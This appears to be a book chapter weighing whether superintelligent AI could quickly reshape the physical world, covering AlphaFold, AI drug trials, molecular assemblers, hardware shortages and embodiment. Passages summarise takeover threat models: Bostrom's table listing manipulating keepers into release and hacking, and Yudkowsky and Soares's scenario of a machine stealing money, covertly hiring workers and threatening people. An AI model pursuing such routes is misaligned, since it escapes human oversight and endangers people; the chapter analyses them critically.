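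Every two years, research groups compete to predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from DeepMind, predicted the proteins' backbones with a typical error of about the width of an atom. The next best group's error was nearly three times as large. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

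AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began with seven protein structures in 1971 and held about 170,000 by 2020. A commonly quoted estimate is that each structure costs $100,000 to determine, which would put the cost of the archive at about $17 billion. AlphaFold also learned from a huge collection of protein sequences from different species. If two amino acids in a chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they probably touch in the folded protein, so related sequences contain clues about its shape.

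Kelly's supporters can claim that AlphaFold confirms his first two premises. AlphaFold learned the shapes of proteins from half a century of laboratory work and the results of evolution, rather than working them out from first principles. It does less well on proteins with few known relatives.

Yudkowsky's supporters can point out that the archive was open to everyone, and that thousands of scientists had the data for years and couldn't extract the answer. AlphaFold did, and a calculation that takes minutes can now often replace an experiment that took months. For ordinary proteins, a kind of thinking has taken the place of most of the experiments.

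Both claims are right, and together they suggest when the same thing could happen elsewhere. The Protein Data Bank contained 170,000 answers to one question, all in the same format and governed by the same chemistry. Ageing has no comparable archive. Such an archive would have to record what many different treatments did to people over their whole lives. A great intelligence might be able to combine the scattered data that do exist. Even experts disagreed before 2020 about whether the protein data were sufficient, so confident predictions about ageing in either direction are premature.

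The scenario Kelly quoted also required designing new proteins, and AI has made progress on that too. In 2023 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used a system called RFdiffusion to design proteins that would attach to chosen targets, and reported that about a fifth of them did. Earlier methods had succeeded much less often. Baker's group still had to make the proteins and test them to find out which ones worked. Nobody has yet designed a set of proteins that assembles itself into a factory.

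### Amodei's forecast for biology

Dario Amodei, a biophysicist by training who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed a way to think about the disagreement in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (the critical chapter on Kurzweil has the same title). In economics, the marginal return to an input such as labour is the extra output from adding one more unit of it while everything else stays the same. Amodei thinks people should likewise ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task would benefit from more intelligence and what else limits progress on it.

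Amodei names five things that can hold intelligence back, which are the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as legislation, and the laws of physics. His example of missing data is close to Kelly's. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He expects that, over time, intelligence will make it possible to get around many of these obstacles, for instance by inventing faster experiments.

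He predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. This would begin only once there are millions of copies of a system that is better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can direct experiments. The results could include cures for most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan.

Amodei forecasts an extraordinary speed-up of about ten times, but fitting a century of progress into an hour would require a speed-up of nearly a million times. His figure is far closer to Kelly's view than to Kurzweil's, even though he sells AI and so has good reason to be enthusiastic about it.

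Amodei supports the factor of ten by arguing that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that people could have made many of them earlier. Researchers noticed the DNA repeats now called CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took about 25 years to turn them into a tool for editing genes. He also thinks clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. Statistics supports him here. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to

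1 / (size of the effect)²

so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many patients. However, a strong effect doesn't make rare or delayed side effects appear any sooner.

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took about eleven months to develop, while vaccines usually take many years. Moderna and American government scientists settled on the design within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The United States authorised the vaccine that December, after a trial with 30,000 volunteers. Designing it instantly would have saved at most two days. The designers also relied on years of earlier experiments with related viruses.

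### Drugs and robot laboratories

AI-designed drugs are a direct test of Amodei's forecast, because a drug has to work in real patients. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues counted trial results for molecules that companies had discovered with AI. In phase 1 trials, which mainly test whether a drug is safe, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2 trials, which test whether a drug helps patients, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about average.

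Ten trials are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern makes sense. AI can learn what makes a molecule safe and easy to absorb from large collections of past results, but often nobody has tested whether blocking a certain protein will relieve a certain disease. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 was safe in a trial that ended in 2023 but relieved itching and inflammation no better than a placebo.

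Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is one of the best results of AI drug design. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to attack and to design the molecule, and says it had a candidate drug within about 18 months. In a trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20 millilitres. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, so a larger trial could easily give a different result. More than three years passed between the first tests in humans and the publication of the trial.

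Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists found with the help of computer simulation and machine learning, succeeded in two large phase 3 trials in 2025. But by the end of that year, no regulator had approved a drug designed by AI. The technology has so far saved developers time mainly before human trials, which still take years.

Robots can speed up laboratory work. In 2023 a team at Berkeley reported that its A-Lab, in which software chose recipes and robots carried them out, had made 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days. Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, examined the data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. In their view, the software had misread the X-ray patterns and mistaken known compounds for new ones. The robots had done the physical work quickly, but the project most needed better thinking.

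A later project combined thinking and robots more successfully. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had planned experiments on making proteins outside living cells and an automated laboratory had carried them out. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent. *Think Twice* predicted this sort of research. The problem suited the method because thousands of mixtures could react side by side and each quickly gave a clear result.

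### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery that it credited mostly to its AI model, Claude. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave Claude "only high-level direction". They asked it to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

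About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching for reverse transcriptases, more than two years of continuous work in total. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they gathered over 200,000 possible ones and narrowed these to about 3,500 candidates, then to about 20. One copy noticed regularly spaced repeats next to the gene for one of these, in viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describe repeating units of about 200 DNA letters with a partner gene beside them. They argue that standard software would have missed the repeats because it sorts sequences only by features chosen in advance.

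Anthropic's biologists then looked at data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers had recorded the RNA that one such virus produces during an infection. The repeats had produced many small RNA molecules. The biologists put the repeats into *E. coli* and found small RNA molecules there too. But Perfil reports that they haven't shown that the supposed enzyme works as one or uses these molecules, and nobody knows what the system does.

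Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already found the same thing. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries CNN's reporting, he says he had put unpublished drafts and analyses describing the system into his private Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he couldn't prove it. He thinks it possible that the model was trained on information related to his research, but more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human guidance than Anthropic's account suggests. Anthropic did not respond when CNN asked for comment.

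Yoon and colleagues cite logs of the search in which Claude spots the repeats by reading the DNA directly. The logs are good evidence of how Claude found the repeats, but they can't show what it had learned beforehand. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, also told CNN that leading experts had guided the search. Until the dispute is resolved, the case is weak evidence that AI can make discoveries on its own.

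It is better evidence about thinkism, because the main points hold whoever found the repeats first. Laboratories had already collected the DNA sequences, and the infection data had been public for about four years. A patient reader could find something in them that most biologists had overlooked, as one would expect from *Think Twice*. But reading the sequences didn't reveal what the system is for. Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, told CNN that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

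Japanese researchers reported the DNA repeats now called CRISPR in 1987. In 2005, several groups noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched that of viruses, and suggested that the repeats were part of a bacterial immune system. Scientists at a food company confirmed this in 2007 by exposing yogurt bacteria to viruses, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. Faster analysis of the DNA might have led to the 2005 suggestion years earlier. The test on bacteria would still have been necessary, but such a test takes only days or weeks because bacteria can divide about every half hour. Finding out whether a treatment based on the tool was safe for people took years of trials, and regulators first approved one in 2023.

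## What it takes to turn knowledge into physical effects

A correct design for a drug or a bridge has no physical effect until someone builds it, which takes materials, tools, energy, money and usually other people's agreement. Power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, is therefore different from intelligence. A brilliant prisoner may be unable to open his cell door, and a crying baby can get a whole household out of bed. Kurzweil's argument works only if great intelligence brings great power, and does so quickly.

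### Bostrom's six superpowers

The best-known account of how this might happen is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He lists six "cognitive superpowers", each a group of skills in which a machine might far surpass people.

| Superpower | Skills | How it would bring power |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Designing better AI | The machine makes itself more intelligent |
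| Strategizing | Planning and forecasting | It reaches distant goals and outwits opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | It recruits supporters, or talks its keepers into releasing it |
| Hacking | Finding flaws in computer systems | It takes over computers, money and machinery |
| Technology research | Designing new technologies | It creates weapons, surveillance systems or spacecraft |
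| Economic productivity | Doing valuable intellectual work | It earns money and buys influence, services and equipment |

Intelligence amplification and strategizing only improve the machine's thinking. Social manipulation, hacking and economic productivity let it use people, machines and goods that already exist. Of these six, only technology research would create abilities nobody has yet, and someone or something still has to build what the machine designs.

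In *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk published on his blog Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski mocks the idea that intelligence brings power. Stephen Hawking, who could barely move, might have studied cats for years without getting his own into a carrier. Einstein had working arms, but if his cat resisted, he would have had to use force and might still have failed. Groups of intelligent beings can fail too. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill emus that were damaging farms, but the birds scattered and escaped.

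These examples are funny but not very convincing. Hawking had assistants and could have asked one to fetch the cat. Vets advise owners to put food in the carrier and sometimes prescribe a sedative. The soldiers did badly, claiming to have killed 986 emus with 9,860 bullets, but the government later offered a bounty, and hunters collected it for more than 57,000 birds in six months of 1934. Cegłowski is right that a mind with no resources can't move a cat, but people who have food, sedatives and money usually get their way with less intelligent animals.

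Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that people who worry about AI should think about power instead of intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate because they have inherited better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the important decisions are about how much power to give AI systems, and that people will make those decisions slowly. They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

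The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle how much power a machine could get. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss power that people choose to hand over, whereas Bostrom's list includes ways of getting power without anyone's consent.

### Amdahl's law

The time, energy, materials, tools and cooperation that stand between a plan and its physical result make up what one can call material friction. It creates the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad described in computing, and a formula named after the American computer designer Gene Amdahl shows how much it matters. If one part of a job takes up a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, the rest still takes 1 − p, so

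speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes ten years, and machines make the thinking a million times faster.

- **If 30 percent of the project is thought**, the speed-up is 1 / (0.7 + 0.3/1,000,000), or about 1.43. Three years of thinking shrink to a minute and a half, but seven years of other work remain.
- **If 90 percent is thought**, the speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,000,000), or just under 10. Nine years of thinking shrink to less than five minutes, and one year of other work remains.

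In the second project, making the machines another million times faster would save less than five minutes. Kurzweil's century of progress in an hour is less plausible. At a million times human speed, a century of thinking takes about 53 minutes, which would leave seven minutes for all of that century's mining, building, growing and testing.

Kurzweil's supporters can object that the physical part of a project isn't fixed. Better planning can reduce the number of prototypes, and workers can carry out many steps at once. If the physical part becomes r times faster, the formula changes to

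speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p)/r + p/s)

With r equal to 5, the first project goes about 7 times faster and the second about 50 times faster. Intelligence has often raised r. Builders traditionally allow concrete 28 days to reach its design strength, but chemists have developed mixes that are strong enough within a day. The disagreement is therefore about how large r can become. Kurzweil expects r to become enormous because he expects people or machines to build molecular assemblers.

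### Drexler's design

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, described assemblers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and in much more technical detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). An assembler would bring reactive molecules together at chosen positions so that they bonded where the design required. Cells already do something similar when a ribosome reads genetic instructions and joins amino acids into a protein one at a time. Drexler proposed using machines of this kind to build a second generation that would be made of stiffer materials, such as diamond, and wouldn't need water to work.

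Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, describes the main parts:

- **A tiny computer.** In one version, molecular locks take the place of transistors. Each occupies 5 cubic nanometres (billionths of a metre) and switches 20 billion times a second.
- **Broadcast instructions.** A central store sends the same commands to trillions of assemblers, and a filter in each one blocks the commands that don't apply to the part it is making. Switching off the broadcast would also stop the assemblers from copying themselves.
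- **An arm with a reactive tip.** The tip adds or removes an atom or a small group of atoms.
- **A sealed chamber.** It holds a near vacuum, which keeps stray molecules away from the work.
- **A power supply.** Electricity or a chemical fuel could provide the energy.

Kurzweil imagines a tabletop-sized unit that could make computers, clothes and cooked meals for pennies a pound. He admits that nobody had produced a complete design when he wrote.

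The plan depends on assemblers that can make more assemblers. Twelve grams of carbon contain 6 × 10^23 atoms. An arm that placed a million atoms a second would need 19 billion years to build 12 grams of material, longer than the universe has existed. A trillion arms would need a week. Drexler estimated that an assembler could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, so one assembler could become a trillion after 40 doublings, or about 11 hours. The limits would then be raw materials, energy and removing waste heat.

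According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Drexler's colleague J. Storrs Hall calculated that a kilogram of mature nanotechnology could replace every building, road, bridge and vehicle in the United States in a week. If he were right, manufacturing would hardly limit how quickly intelligence could change the physical world.

### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. He became interested in nanotechnology after reading *Engines of Creation*, but he came to think assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he argued that because several neighbouring atoms move during a chemical reaction, an assembler would need a separate finger to control each one, and the fingers would be too fat to fit. He also argued that they would be too sticky to let go of the atoms they carried. The Foresight Nanotech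 Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes him as concluding that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

Drexler answered in an open letter, and the two men continued the argument in print. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces their letters. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers, which enzymes and ribosomes also lack. He argued that a machine only has to position the molecule, because the atoms in it hold one another in place.

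Smalley took this to mean that an assembler would contain something like an enzyme. He said it would then need water, and that chemistry in water can't produce steel, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. Drexler replied that he meant a factory without enzymes, in which conveyors would carry molecules to small arms that would press them together. The machinery would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were due to react.

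In his last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He argued that a reaction depends on the motion of many atoms at once, while a robot arm can push in only a few directions. He compared this to shoving a boy and a girl together to make them fall in love. He expected the reactions that worked reliably this way to make "a very, very short list".

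Smalley was wrong to say that enzymes work only in water. Kurzweil points to a 1984 experiment in which they worked in organic solvents. But Kurzweil unfairly reduces Smalley's argument to the claim that whatever doesn't exist today is impossible. Smalley supported his conclusion with a reason that chemists could test.

The New Atlantis commented a year later that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's ideas. However, surviving criticism is far from having a working design. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes the biochemist Steven Edwards, who looked through *Nanosystems* and found drawings of gears and bearings but no blueprint for an assembler.

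Fraser Stoddart, who shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on molecular machines, was even more dismissive than Smalley. He told Adam Becker that scaling a car or a bicycle down to molecular size "just makes no sense" and would never work. He expected molecular machines to become useful in medicine, but thought they would not be based in any way on the engines of the industrial revolution.

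One reason to agree with Stoddart is that heat keeps molecules in constant motion. If an arm behaves like a spring of stiffness K, heat moves its tip by a typical distance of

x = √(kT/K)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so the arm could hit the right one. An arm a hundred times softer would wobble by 0.2 nanometres and often miss. This is why Drexler wanted to build with diamond. On paper, then, heat doesn't rule out a stiff assembler. Stoddart's experience counts for more on the question of whether anyone can make one, since chemists know how to make soft molecules in great variety and have never made a diamond arm.

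### Building with single atoms in 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has begun to test Drexler's kind of chemistry in the laboratory. Its researchers include Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who have worked on the theory for decades.

The company's method is a variation on the scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. Researchers have used such tips to move single atoms since 1990, but they rarely know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed the arrangement. Their probe is a flat crystal of silicon, and the sharp points are specially made molecules standing upright on the surface below. Each molecule works both as a microscope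 tip and as a tool:

1. The researchers use a molecule to take an image of the probe and choose a place to work.
2. They raise the voltage to knock an iodine atom off the top of the molecule, which leaves a reactive end.
3. They line up this end with the chosen atom and set the voltage to zero.
4. They bring the two surfaces together, pull them apart and take another image. If nothing has changed, they go slightly closer, by 50 trillionths of a metre at a time.

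Barrera and colleagues removed a single chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 attempts.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the method to add atoms. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon and placed a pair of carbon atoms in the gap, succeeding in 184 of 197 attempts. Their largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. They also added new pairs to existing ones to make chains of four atoms. Building two such chains side by side took four transfers, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent, so the chance of all four succeeding was about 70 percent.

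In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), the same tool did much worse on bare silicon. It delivered its carbon in 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose, mainly by replacing one of its germanium atoms with carbon. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

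These papers come from the company developing the method, but they are good evidence against Smalley's main claim. The researchers pushed molecules together in a vacuum, without water, enzymes or fingers, and usually got the reaction they wanted. The results also partly support him. Changing a single atom in the tool changed the outcome, so the chemistry is as delicate as he thought, and only three kinds of reaction are reliable so far: removing hydrogen, adding pairs of carbon atoms and removing silicon.

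An assembler would need to be far more reliable. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, it could average no more than about one error in 1.4 million steps. Even the perfect record of 163 successes is consistent with an error rate of nearly 2 percent. Correcting mistakes would help, and Blue and colleagues have used a tool to remove a stray silicon atom left by an earlier step. The work is also slow, since the researchers stop to take an image after each attempt, whereas Drexler wanted a million steps a second. They did most of the work at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and their equipment can't copy itself.

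The history of the carbon tool shows how long it can take to turn knowledge into a physical result. In 2003, Merkle and Freitas published calculations for a tool that would place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. Twenty-three years later, Cowie and colleagues, including both men, reported placing such pairs on silicon. More money or better ideas might have shortened the wait. But the researchers also had to learn how to make the molecules, prepare clean probes and interpret the images, none of which the original calculations covered.

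In 2003 Kurzweil predicted that assemblers would help to overcome poverty, pollution and disease by the 2020s. The decade is more than half over, and no machine can make a cooked meal out of molecules. He remained confident in 2024, saying that researchers had "actually shown" that nanotechnology could produce a one-litre computer as powerful as all human brains together. *Machines of Loving Grace* replies that nobody has shown this, and that only a sketch exists of how such a computer might work. None of this proves that assemblers are impossible. But Kurzweil relies on them to explain how intelligence will overcome material friction, and the same friction has delayed them.

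### Acting through people, money and networks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a machine might not need assemblers if it could use existing workers and factories. They say a superintelligence with an internet connection could earn or steal money and pay people to do physical work without telling them who they were working for. It could also persuade or threaten people and break into the computers that control equipment. They add that it would probably use methods nobody had thought of, just as the Aztecs couldn't have predicted what a Spanish gun would do.

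The best reply to Cegłowski's cat argument is that intelligence can act through other people. Presidents and company directors do little physical work themselves, but they can have a dam built or a city bombed.

Small examples of such influence already exist. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to the chatbot Truth Terminal after talking with it online, although the chatbot's creator still managed its account. Software can also do physical damage. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by changing their speed. But its makers reportedly had to test it on real centrifuges first, and Iran soon replaced the broken ones.

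The best evidence about persuasion is a June 2026 study, "AI systems out-persuade expert humans", by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In it, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and, on average, raised nearly three times as much real money per conversation as professional canvassers. An AI system could also hold many conversations at once.

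This result seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They could answer that donating to charity isn't really against the donor's interests, since many people are glad to have given. Persuading a technician to hand over a dangerous virus would be a much harder test. Organisations that handle such materials also usually require more than one person's approval.

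The study also doesn't show that persuasion grows without limit. In earlier experiments, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people. Models trained with ten times as much computing power shifted opinions by only about 1.6 percentage points more. Training models specifically to persuade made a bigger difference, but it also made their claims less accurate.

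Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require unlimited persuasion, because a machine could do terrible harm by persuading only a few people. Kurzweil's claim requires much more than persuasion. Money and persuasion let a machine direct what people and their equipment can already do, but a machine that persuaded every chemist on Earth to help it still wouldn't have an assembler until the chemists learned to build one. The reply is therefore stronger as a warning about machines taking control of the existing world than as support for the idea that they could soon remake it.

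### Shortages of chips, memory and electricity

The AI industry shows that money and cooperation aren't enough to get equipment quickly. Its largest companies are among the richest in the world, and their suppliers are eager to sell to them, but in 2026 the companies still can't get all the equipment they want.

The most advanced AI chips come mainly from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and a new chip factory takes two or three years to build. Memory is scarce too. In October 2025 the South Korean company SK Hynix announced that customers had already bought all the memory chips it could make in 2026. Manufacturers had switched much of their production to the type of memory AI chips need, which left less memory for phones and laptops and raised its price.

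Electricity may be the hardest of the three to obtain. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in late 2025 that he could end up with chips in storage because he had nowhere with enough power to plug them in. Companies that want to generate their own electricity must wait several years for large gas turbines. Connecting a big data centre to the grid can take just as long, because it often requires new power lines and transformers.

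Governments have noticed that AI depends on these supplies. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, says the Biden administration denied China the most advanced chips mainly because officials expected AI that could improve itself. But he thinks the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, suggests that chips give the United States less control than those officials believed, because better software can make up for some missing hardware.

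Determined people can also reduce the delays. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days, when such projects usually took years. It got round the usual obstacles by moving into an empty factory and bringing in portable gas turbines. This worked only because other people had already built the factory, the turbines and the chips.

Today's AI systems are not superintelligent, so these shortages don't show what a superintelligence could do. It might design chips that need less power, or direct robots that build factories and more robots. Such robots would be Kurzweil's best alternative to assemblers because they need no new chemistry. If they doubled the world's industrial capacity every year, that capacity would grow a thousandfold in ten years. That would be far faster than any growth in history but much slower than Drexler's assemblers,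 which would double ten times in less than three hours.

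## Whether intelligence needs a body

Robots that build factories would have to untangle cables, pour concrete and open badly packed crates. Machines are much worse at such tasks than at mathematics, and some philosophers and scientists think this is not only an engineering problem. They hold that thinking depends on embodiment, or having a body that senses and acts. If they are right, a computer that has only processed text lacks something that intelligence requires.

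People who say this may mean any of three things:

- **Acquisition:** A mind needs a body to become intelligent.
- **Exercise:** A mind needs a body to use its intelligence, even after it has finished learning.
- **Constitution:** Bodily activity is part of what thinking is.

According to the acquisition and exercise theses, intelligence depends causally on a body. On the constitutive thesis, the body is also part of what makes up intelligence, as vegetables are part of a stew and the stove that heats it is not. The developmental psychologist Linda Smith (2005) defends a version of the acquisition thesis that she calls the embodiment hypothesis, in which intelligence emerges as an organism senses its environment and acts on it.

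### Dreyfus, the enactivists and Brooks

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, when AI researchers mostly wrote programs as lists of facts and rules. He objected that a fact matters only in some situations. A program would therefore need rules for deciding which facts matter now, then further rules for applying those rules, and so on without end. He argued that people avoid this regress because they have bodies with needs and habits, which make some things stand out. A hungry person in a kitchen, for example, notices the bread without first considering the colour of the ceiling.

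Dreyfus was largely right about programs made of explicit rules, which never acquired common sense. But his argument shows only that rules can't pick out what is relevant and that bodies help people do so. There might be other ways to do it. Today's language models usually pick out the relevant part of a question, and they learned to do so from examples, without a body or rules written by a programmer.

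The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch defended the constitutive thesis in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Their view, enactivism, is that an animal and its world take shape together through what the animal does, rather than the mind building an inner picture of a ready-made world. Colour is one of their main examples. Most people have three kinds of colour-sensitive cell in the eye and pigeons have at least four, so a pigeon probably sees differences that people can't. The colours in an animal's world therefore depend partly on its body.

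This is a good argument about colour, but it is harder to extend to arithmetic. If a pigeon and a person each had seven seeds and lost two, each would have five left, whatever their eyes were like.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar position by building machines. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he described robots that had no central map or plan. One of them worked in layers:

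1. The lowest layer kept the robot away from obstacles.
2. The next made it wander.
3. The third made it head for distant places it could detect.

All the layers ran at once. Each layer connected sensing directly to movement, and a higher layer could override a lower one. The robot didn't need to remember where a chair was, because it could sense the chair when it got there.

Brooks also appealed to evolution. Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects and fish, but people have had writing for only about 5,000 years. He inferred that moving and perceiving are the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. He concluded that researchers should start by building complete creatures, however stupid, and gradually make them more capable.

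The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?" that this method would reach its limits. A robot can avoid a chair by sensing it, but planning next year's holiday or following someone's advice requires thinking about things that aren't there to sense. In "Intelligence without Robots", the computer scientist Oren Etzioni accepted the goal of building complete agents in real environments but argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. He noted that an operating system or a database is also a real environment, and that experiments there are inexpensive. Later work supports his proposal, since AI systems that write and test programs now work in such environments, and their developers did not have to build insect-like robots first.

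### Kittens, infants and drawers

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein ran the best-known experiment on embodiment. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten walked around in a harness, while the other sat in a basket that a mechanism moved whenever the first kitten moved, so the two saw much the same things. Held and Hein then placed each kitten on a board between a shallow drop and a deep one, both covered with glass. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, but those that had ridden in the basket showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

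The passive kittens might have failed the test because they had become timid or sluggish. To rule this out, Hein and colleagues later gave each kitten both experiences, one through each eye. The kitten walked with only one eye uncovered and rode with only the other uncovered. It later passed the test when it used the eye it had walked with and failed when it used the other.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that passive kittens fail because they are bored. In their experiment, some kittens that couldn't walk around watched toy cars race on a track, and these kittens learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one. Attention may therefore matter more than walking. Even on Held's interpretation, the experiments support only the acquisition thesis, and only for guiding movement by sight.

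Infants make a mistake that seems to tie thinking more closely to the body. An adult hides a toy under one lid, A, several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it under a second lid, B, while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, infants 7 to 12 months old often reach for A again. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who discovered the error, thought infants didn't yet understand that objects exist independently of their own actions.

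*The dynamics of embodiment* (Thelen, Schöner and colleagues, 2001) explains the error without referring to infants' beliefs about objects. In its model, each possible reach has a level of activation. Seeing the toy go under B raises the activation for B, but this fades during the delay. Earlier reaches leave a longer-lasting memory that favours A. Suppose the activation for B starts at 8 and halves every second, while the activation for A stays at 3. B is still higher after one second, at 4 to 3, but A is higher after two seconds, at 3 to 2. Older infants do better because their activation for B can sustain itself after the toy has disappeared.

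Two earlier findings by members of the same group support this account. Infants made the error even when there was no toy and the adult only waved the lids, so the error can't depend entirely on beliefs about hidden objects. Infants who sat for the A trials often reached correctly if someone stood them up before the B trial. The change of posture apparently weakened their memory of the earlier reaches, which suggests that this memory was partly of how the body had moved.

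*An embodied theory in search of a body* (Munakata, Sahni and Yerys, 2001) questions how embodied the model is. The objection has some merit, because the model is a set of equations run on a computer, with no physical arm. In other studies, infants who reached for the wrong lid still looked longer, as if surprised, when an adult revealed the toy in the wrong place, so they may have known more about where the toy was than their reaching showed.

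A popular experiment on adults has held up less well. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to indicate whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from their body. People answered faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as pulling the hand back after reading "Open the drawer". Many researchers took this as evidence that people understand sentences about actions by partly rehearsing the actions, which would support the exercise thesis. In 2022 Richard Morey and colleagues, including Glenberg and Kaschak, reported repeating one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. No laboratory found a reliable effect, and the average effect was essentially zero.

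An experiment in 1947 also provided direct evidence against a simple form of the exercise thesis, the view of some early twentieth-century psychologists that thinking consists of tiny movements of the muscles used for speech. An anaesthetist named Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with curare while a machine kept him breathing. He afterwards described what they had said and done while he couldn't move. Thinking evidently doesn't require movement from moment to moment. But Smith could still hear and feel, and he had used his muscles all his life, so the experiment doesn't show that a mind could do without a body.

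### A cause or a part

Walking may help kittens learn to see depth without being part of seeing. The American philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think defenders of embodiment often mistake something that influences a mental process for a part of that process, an error they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. One of their targets is Andy Clark and David Chalmers's idea that a forgetful man's notebook can be part of his memory. Adams and Aizawa illustrate the fallacy with a pencil that is said to think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician.

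Clark replied that the joke's reasoning would also rule out brain cells, which are part of the system that thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 even though no single cell thinks it. In his view, a thing becomes part of the thinking because of the job it does within the whole system, not just because it is connected to a thinker.

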